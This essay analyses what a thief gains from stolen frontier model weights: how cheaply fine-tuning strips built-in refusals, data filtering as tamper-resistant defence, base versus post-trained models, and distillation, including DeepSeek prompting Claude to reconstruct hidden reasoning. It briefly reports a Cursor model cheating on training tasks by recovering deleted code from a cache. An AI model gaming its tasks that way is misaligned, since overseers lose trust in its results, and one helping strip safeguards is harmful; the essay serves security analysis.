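To look for the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models pretrained for longer lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. Smaller adjustments did less harm but also taught the models less.

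This probably wouldn't be a serious obstacle with a stolen frontier model. The problem appeared in OLMo-1B after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, but not in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Training a model of K3's size on 50 trillion tokens would use only 18 tokens per parameter, or 480 counting only the parameters active for each token. Tokens per parameter may not be the right measure, and Springer and colleagues did not fine-tune anything larger than 7 billion parameters. But companies now sell fine-tuning of models with trillions of parameters as a routine service, which they could hardly do if fine-tuning usually ruined the models.

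### What happens to the safeguards

The refusals that a model learns in post-training are part of its weights. Developers also try to prevent misuse with separate programs that run on their own servers. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic's automated systems screen queries to its closed models for hacking and biological-weapons risks, and the company can shut down accounts.

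The model file does not include the protections that run on the developer's servers. When a thief runs the model on other machines, the developer cannot see the prompts and has no account to close. A thief who also copied the screening programs would have no reason to turn them on.

A stolen model's weights include its trained refusals, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals cheaply. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). *TamperBench* (2026), the paper behind that announcement, describes nine kinds of tampering. The 21 models included base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, and versions that other researchers had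 specially hardened. Defences that developers add during safety training largely failed.

O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless material can undo a model's safeguards. A thief who only wanted to adapt the model to a new field might therefore accidentally make it refuse less.

Removing refusals only gives the thief access to knowledge the model already contains, so developers could respond by making the weights harder to change or by keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of them from the start.

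### Weights that resist tampering

Most attempts to harden weights start from a finished model, and O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo them. A step is one adjustment of the weights after one batch of examples. The researchers suspected that post-training suppresses knowledge without removing it from the weights, so a little more training can bring it back. If the model had never learned the facts, an attacker would need to teach them from the beginning.

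To test this, they trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the text. For the others, they filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. A simple program searched every document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of the documents passed. In the more selective version, a small language model then checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

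O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. They first removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a stricter version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

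The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, and their protection lasted more than ten times as long as the best post-training defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on the filtered models but quickly disabled those other defences. The team also added false information about biology to the training data, but this did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test.

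This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after the weights are stolen, but 10,000 steps is not much of a barrier. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can almost certainly manage thousands more. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training data. The public dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. They also say that the relationship between the effort of collecting such data and the damage it could do is poorly understood.

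Filtering has a more basic weakness too, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. O'Brien and colleagues add that where a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could find it without the model. A strong model could still help that person understand and apply it, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

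It is also unclear how well the results carry over to a frontier model. The test models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and were weaker than other open models of their size. A model that reasons much better might infer some of the filtered-out facts from the biology that remained in its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts that appear in only a few documents. In other researchers' experiments, removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. Hacking ability would probably also be difficult to filter out, because it draws on general programming skill, which a developer could hardly remove from a model that customers mainly use to write software.

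Legitimate biologists would also lose access to the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would not have the database. But it would be a much smaller file than the weights, and a thief who could copy the weights might be able to copy it too.

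## Is the base model or the post-trained model the more valuable target?

A frontier developer normally keeps at least two versions of a model's weights, the base model and the post-trained model that customers use. The two are about the same size, so a thief with time to copy only one would have to choose.

Pretraining has traditionally taken most of the compute, but a thief who steals the post-trained model also gets most of what the model learned in pretraining, because post-training only adjusts the base model's weights. The base model is worth more only if post-training removed something the thief wants or interferes with the thief's own training. Even then, the thief has to weigh that advantage against the difficulty of repeating the developer's post-training.

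### How post-training became expensive

In 2024, post-training could still take less than 0.2% of a model's training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning alone to turn the same base model into R1-Zero, a model that reasons at length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. If pretraining compute stayed the same, a developer that started at 3.75% would reach 37.5% after one tenfold increase and 375% after a second.

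OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they currently split compute between pretraining and post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the laboratories as intent on scaling up reinforcement learning. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which prepares training data for several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Neither source gives the size of the shift. It has also been uneven. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), post-training took about nine days, and pretraining still accounted for most of the chip-hours.

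The highest recent figure is for Composer 2.5, a model from Cursor, an American company that makes programming software. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review* (2026) attributes 85% of the total compute to Cursor's own training and 15% to Moonshot's. This figure is second-hand, and Cursor's share seems to include further pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning.

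Reinforcement learning also costs more than its share of compute suggests. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

### What the post-trained weights contain

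A thief can use a post-trained model immediately. With modest fine-tuning, a thief could teach a base model to follow instructions, but would find it much harder to reproduce the results of long reinforcement learning on realistic tasks.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor did that training. The model practised on programming tasks in separate virtual machines, each able to run a full set of programming tools and a browser. Each cluster managed hundreds of thousands of these machines and could start more than 500 a second. Cursor also ran a copy of its product's servers so that the tools would behave as they do for customers. One small technical choice, a faster but less exact method of division, made training collapse after about a hundred steps.

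Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next version, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The model learned to cheat, once by recovering a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch it. A thief who took the finished weights would get the results of this work without needing the tasks, the machines or the monitoring.

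Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own programming benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. However, Cursor built that benchmark from its own engineers' work and designed the training to match that kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% that Moonshot reported for K2.5. Post-training may therefore be worth much less to a thief whose tasks differ from the developer's.

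More compute will not necessarily make up for a poor post-training recipe. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Many changes to the recipe affected only the speed of improvement, but some changed the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. On the fitted curves, no amount of compute would have taken the lower-precision recipe past 52%. A thief with the base model and plenty of chips but a worse recipe could likewise fall short of the developer's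 results.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

How much a thief would lose by taking only the base model depends partly on a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach. Their measure was pass@k: the model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the chance of solving the problem is

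1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but at least one of 256 attempts succeeds 92% of the time. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for large k measures the range of problems it can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics and science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than its trained version within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within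 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the originals' success. The team read one original model's answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them.

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite in 2025 for ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which ProRL's first author co-wrote, describes the method and retests the resulting models. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It used several techniques to keep the model's answers varied through a long training run, including a penalty for straying too far from a reference copy and periodic updates to that copy.

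Wu and colleagues gave the models at least 1,024 attempts at each question. Out of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original solved. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt and the original 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Liu and colleagues were therefore right that prolonged training can produce new abilities, but across all the questions the model lost more correct solutions than it gained.

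Later experiments mostly support Yue and colleagues, at least for mathematics and science. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models, including ProRL's second version, with their starting models. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the improvement. Much of the rest came from finishing within the length limit or making fewer mistakes. Yang's starting models had already learned reasoning from other models or in earlier post-training,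 which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems so that they could control exactly what each model had seen. The models learned problems of 2 to 10 steps in pretraining. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length, but using it on problems of 11 to 14 steps raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Training on much longer problems worked less well, because the models almost never solved one and so had little to learn from. Mathematics and programming are common in the pretraining data of real models, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw so little that was new.

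Results look better for reinforcement learning on tasks that involve using tools over many steps, which are probably less common in pretraining data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that average performance and the best of several attempts improved together. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to gather and use knowledge did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show whether the starting model would eventually catch up, since the original models in the experiments by Yue and colleagues often needed far more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that scaling reinforcement learning can make new tasks possible that no amount of extra inference could achieve before, but it also calls the data on such scaling limited.

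A thief who only wants to use the model has little reason to care whether post-training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, because greater reliability alone could turn a useless agent into a good one. Making 256 attempts costs 256 times as much as making one, and the thief must then be able to recognise the correct answer. That is often easy when the answer is a computer program with good tests, but hard when it is a business plan. Reliability also matters more in longer tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time.

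The dispute matters more to a laboratory that wants to do its own reinforcement learning, because this training can only strengthen correct answers that the model sometimes produces. In Yang's training run, the success rate on a problem rose only after the model had solved it once. If the developer's post-training has made some solutions too rare to turn up, the laboratory would do better to start from the base model.

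### Can one be turned into the other?

To turn a base model into the developer's post-trained model, a thief would have to repeat the developer's post-training or find something as good. Getting a post-trained model to behave like a base model looks much easier. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a post-trained open-weight model. Less than two weeks later Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version that behaves like a base model, as VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* reported. Morris used a LoRA adapter that changed only three layers and had 60 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion, according to the model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*. The altered model continues any kind of text and no longer reasons before it answers.

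Morris called the model a research prototype, and outsiders can't check how closely it matches OpenAI's original base model without access to that model. It may write like a base model without having recovered the solutions that became rare in post-training. Yue and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on one of their trained models, making its output more random until its answers were as varied as its base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

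Even so, a capable laboratory may not need the true base model. Cursor says it started from Moonshot's open-source checkpoint, and the model Moonshot released had already been through reinforcement learning, according to the company's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Cursor had permission to use the model under what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). It continued pretraining on a large amount of code, then ran its own reinforcement learning, and the result came close to the best closed models at programming. Starting from the post-trained model may still have made the result somewhat worse, but nobody has published a comparison with the same training applied to the pure base model.

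A thief who took both models could also combine them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning (RL). On 120 competition problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time and the RL-trained model 19.3%. In the combined setup, the base model wrote the answers, but the RL-trained model's most likely token was used wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Within 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone, but it requires running both models for every token.

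### Which file suits which thief

The post-trained model is more valuable to a thief who wants to use it immediately. Its refusals are a minor obstacle because fine-tuning can remove them cheaply. With the base model, the thief would have to rebuild the reliability that makes an agent useful and would gain little in return.

A laboratory with weak post-training has even more reason to steal the post-trained model. It could use the model immediately and train its own models on the outputs. With only the base model, it would have to do the post-training itself, and more chips might not help if the gains from its recipe level off early.

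The base model makes the most sense for a laboratory with strong post-training, its own tasks and plenty of compute, especially if it wants a model for different work from the developer's. The laboratory would get the full range of the base model's answers and none of the habits the developer trained in. But if the developer spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the laboratory would have to spend a similar amount to catch up, and Cursor's experience suggests that it could build on the post-trained model instead. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, fewer laboratories will be better off with the base model alone.

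## How much more do the weights give than access through an API?

Most customers use a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and receive an answer. A rival laboratory can buy the same access, or get it by deception, and train its own model on the answers. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

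A thief with the weights would often want to distil the model too. The stolen model may be too expensive to run for many users, and a company that can't openly sell it could sell a student model trained on it. But rivals can already distil from the API, so theft is worth only what it gives them beyond that.

### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

In the simplest form of distillation, the laboratory collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student to predict them. If the teacher wrote token x and the student had given it probability q(x), the loss for that token is

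loss = −log q(x)

Someone with the weights can also read the probability the teacher gave to every other token in its vocabulary, which may hold 150,000 of them. The student can then learn to match the whole list. If p_a is the teacher's probability for token a and q_a is the student's, the usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_a log(p_a / q_a)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and it is zero when the two lists are identical.

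Suppose the student is predicting the next token after "Take the tablets with". Training changes its score for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. The target is the teacher's probability for each token if the full list is available, but with only a single sampled token, it is 100% for that token and zero for the rest.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the full list | Push if the teacher wrote "water" |
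| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water | 60% | 80% | −20 | +20 |
| food | 25% | 10% | +15 | −10 |
| milk | 10% | 5% | +5 | −5 |
| all others | 5% | 5% | 0 | −5 |

The student is too sure of "water", yet six times out of ten the sampled text makes it even surer. The other four samples sharply reduce its confidence, and over many samples the average is exactly −20. Sampled text therefore eventually leads to the same result, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) points out, but it is slow. Estimating milk's 10% to within about one percentage point would take about 900 samples of the same sentence. With the weights, a thief can compute all 150,000 probabilities in one pass.

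Developers sometimes soften the list first. The model calculates a raw score z_a for each token, and dividing the scores by a temperature τ changes how sharply the probabilities differ:

p_a = exp(z_a / τ) / Σ exp(z_b / τ)

In the example, the teacher gives water 6 times the probability of milk at τ = 1 but only about 2.4 times at τ = 2, so raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens count for more in the student's training. The loss becomes −τ² Σ p_a log q_a, with both models' probabilities calculated at temperature τ. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 in *Distillation Scaling Laws* and got the best language models at τ = 1.

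They also tested how much of the list a student needs. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens, out of about 32,000, raised the student's loss by 0.11, which is substantial given that the whole divergence in the tablet example is 0.13. But when they gave the real next token in the text a 30% weight in the training, the difference shrank to 0.01 or less. An API that returned the top hundred or so probabilities would therefore give away most of what the full list offers. Some APIs have offered the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens, but a developer can withdraw that access at any time.

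### When a teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a gap that shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data. The teacher's size affects the student's loss only by changing the teacher's loss.

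In distillation, improving the teacher past a certain point makes the student worse, because the student can't imitate a model that far ahead of it well. Ordinary training on text catches up with distillation if the student has enough data, though a larger student needs more. A developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student would do better to train the student directly.

The last of these conditions favours the thief, who gets the teacher without training it but still has to pay to run it. For each token, training the student takes about six operations per active parameter and running the teacher takes two. A student with 10 billion active parameters would therefore need 60 billion operations per token, and a teacher the size of Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would need 208 billion. Over 10 trillion tokens, on B300 chips that cost $4 an hour each and run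 at a quarter of their theoretical speed, training the student would cost about $1.3 million and running the teacher about $4.6 million.

A customer could hardly do this through an API. At Moonshot's price of $3 per million tokens read, having the teacher read 10 trillion tokens would cost $30 million, and the API would not normally return the teacher's probabilities for the customer's own text. Distillation on the scale of pretraining is therefore practical only with the weights. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a laboratory with 10 trillion tokens of good text may have enough for ordinary training to work as well. The experiments also measured how well models predict ordinary web text, which is only loosely related to how well they reason or use tools.

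### Letting the student write and the teacher grade

A student that learns from the teacher's text only ever sees situations the teacher gets into. When it later makes a mistake that the teacher would never make, it has had no practice at recovering, and in a long answer the errors pile up. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer itself, and the teacher's probabilities serve as a grade for every token:

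penalty = log q(x) − log p(x)

In the tablet example, the student gets a penalty of 0.29 for writing "water", because it gives that word a higher probability than the teacher does, and a reward of 0.92 for writing "food". The average penalty over the tokens the student writes is KL(q ‖ p), the reverse KL divergence.

Grading takes little compute because the teacher only reads the answer, while the smaller student does the slow work of writing it. Grading also provides much more information than ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives about one bit per attempt. A teacher that grades a 5,000-token attempt gives feedback on every token.

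According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the company used its large models to train its small ones in this way, which took a tenth of the GPU hours of its full four-stage post-training. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the company's direct comparison of this method with reinforcement learning. All the student models had first trained on teacher-written answers. AIME 2024 is a school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

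| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | not reported | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 6.8-point gap between the two methods amounts to about two problems. The tenfold difference in compute is more impressive. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team also found that distillation improved pass@64, which reinforcement learning often fails to do. This suggests that a teacher can pass on solutions the student would not have found alone.

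Thinking Machines Lab then repeated the exercise with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Training on a teacher model's answers to 400,000 prompts, with the reasoning included in full, brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with another 77,000 prompts raised that to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written answers instead would take about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computing as on-policy distillation, depending on whether one counts the computing used to write the answers.

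This is the closest published comparison of a thief with an API customer, because the customer can collect the teacher's answers but usually can't get its probabilities for the student's tokens. The estimate for 2 million prompts is an extrapolation, and the company sells a service on which customers can run the more efficient method. Training the student on all that text takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, which costs only roughly $3,300 on the B300s above, so a laboratory that can only use the API could pay for the less efficient method.

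The saving is larger when the alternative is reinforcement learning. In another of the company's experiments, a model needed 70 steps of reinforcement learning to reach a certain level in mathematics. A fresh copy of the base model, with the trained model as its teacher, reached the same level in fewer than ten steps, using a fiftieth to a hundredth of the computing. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this to mean that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for good strategies, and that copying a strategy takes little computing once it has been found. So the more computing a developer puts into reinforcement learning, the more a thief can save by distilling the result.

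If fine-tuning damages a stolen model, the thief could also repair it by using the original model as its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Further training with the original model as teacher raised the instruction-following score to 83%, and the model kept its new knowledge.

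### DeepSeek V4 and the limits of the method

By 2026 several large developers had adopted on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.AI's GLM-5 as examples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields, each with its own reinforcement learning, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for its previous model.

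DeepSeek trained the student to match each teacher's full list of probabilities at every token. Grading only the token the student wrote takes less computation, but it gives noisy feedback that often makes training unstable. Storing the full lists would have taken far too much space, with more than 100,000 numbers per token from each teacher. (Busbridge and colleagues calculated that storing them for 2 trillion tokens would take 260 petabytes, even with their much smaller vocabulary.) So DeepSeek saved each teacher's last internal state, a much shorter list of numbers, and recalculated the probabilities from it when needed, which is possible only with the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the system as able to handle practically any number of teachers with trillions of parameters each, so a laboratory with such a system could add a stolen model as one more teacher.

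Distilling from a stolen model might not work as well, though, because DeepSeek's specialists and the Qwen3 teachers were closely related to their students. On-policy distillation works best when the student and teacher reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student hasn't already learned. An unrelated model may meet only the second condition. A larger teacher isn't always better, either. Thinking Machines Lab used an 8-billion-parameter teacher in its own experiment because it performed slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one.

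*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) attributes much of the benefit of on-policy distillation to discouraging the student from writing very unlikely tokens, which doesn't require a teacher. On AIME 2024, a teacher-free method built on that idea beat on-policy distillation by almost 17 percentage points. The student had only 1.7 billion parameters, and small models write more nonsense than large ones, so the result may not hold for larger students. If it does, anyone could get some of the published gains without a stolen teacher.

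Tokenizers are a more practical obstacle. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. One might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another into "unbeliev" and "able". The teacher's probabilities after "un" then have no counterpart in the student. A laboratory can still grade the student's text, though more coarsely, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities over the whole word and comparing the totals. Matching the full lists of probabilities is much harder. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions a training system, KDFlow, that supports distillation across tokenizers, so engineers have at least partial solutions. A thief who trains a new student from scratch can avoid the problem by giving it the teacher's tokenizer, which the thief needs anyway to run the stolen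 model. An API customer who trains on plain text doesn't have this problem.

### What an API customer has to do without

The most valuable thing missing from an API is probably the model's reasoning. Frontier models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and their developers restrict access to it. A model trained on another model's output learns mainly from this reasoning. The 400,000 answers in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment included it, and similar data from DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning, brought an older 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to nearly 70% on AIME 2024. Customers try to get around the restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction may be useful, but it probably leaves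 out many of the false starts and corrections in the original reasoning, which a thief would get in full.

An API also doesn't provide token-by-token grades, but it can supply a coarser substitute. Anthropic writes that DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a list of criteria so that it could use the marks as scores in its own reinforcement learning. Laboratories can also have the model invent tens of thousands of practice tasks, and neither method requires the model's probabilities.

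Being able to run more queries is a fairly small advantage of having the weights. The largest campaign that Anthropic has disclosed involved 28.8 million exchanges. At 5,000 tokens per answer, that would be 144 billion tokens, which would cost about $2.2 million at $15 per million. That is not much for a large company, and shared subscriptions can lower the price. A thief running a model the size of K3 on 1,800 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used for its whole service in early 2025, could generate as many tokens in two or three days.

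An API customer's harder problem is staying hidden. The developer sees every prompt, so it can tell what the customer is working on. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched the timing of another company's campaign to that company's product plans. A developer that suspects a customer can close the account or secretly degrade its answers, as American agencies now recommend. The customer may then unknowingly train on bad data. Once a thief has the weights, the developer can't see the prompts, cut off access or degrade the answers.

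A thief keeps the model even if the developer closes accounts or retires old versions, but has to steal again to get a newer one. An API customer who evades detection gets each new model on the day of its release. The customer also uses the developer's chips, while a thief has to find their own, which is a real advantage of the API for a laboratory short of chips.

### What rivals have obtained without theft

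In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that in June Anthropic wrote to two American senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes what those operators were seeking.

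| Company accused | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | more than 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | more than 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | more than 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

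Alibaba's alleged traffic averages only about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have. The companies bought access from resellers, which mixed the companies' traffic with that of ordinary customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

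The American government took up the accusation in a White House memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on what the title of NSA's announcement (2026) called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China-based companies. The advisory names the four companies above, plus StepFun and Z.AI, and lists the American models each one used. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They add that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but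 SecureWorld notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction.

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February accusations. Alibaba did not immediately comment in June, and none of the six firms accused in September answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). China's commerce ministry said that the claims were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li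 (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-owned Global Times. The technique is common, as the ministry says, but the accusation is about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

### How much of Chinese progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies call distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Just Security, a law and policy journal, claims only that China's gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, while Beijing has an interest in denying the charge. None of them has published a measurement that would settle the matter, such as a comparison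 of two models that differ only in whether they were trained with Claude's outputs.

The volume of data rules out the strongest version of the American claim. Even the 144 billion tokens assumed above for Alibaba would be less than 1.5% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than half the number of prompts that Thinking Machines Lab used to bring one small model to 60% on a mathematics test. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and according to the advisory, DeepSeek also drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok.

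DeepSeek's base models, which have had no post-training, also improved a great deal. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the largest V4 base model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, while the V3.2 base model scored 28.3%. A smaller V4 base model beat the V3.2 base model on most tests with fewer than half as many parameters. These are the company's own measurements, and its pretraining data may include some text written by American models. But a few billion tokens of answers about coding and reasoning can hardly explain such a broad improvement. A model's answers also don't reveal how to design a more efficient architecture or make code run faster on a chip.

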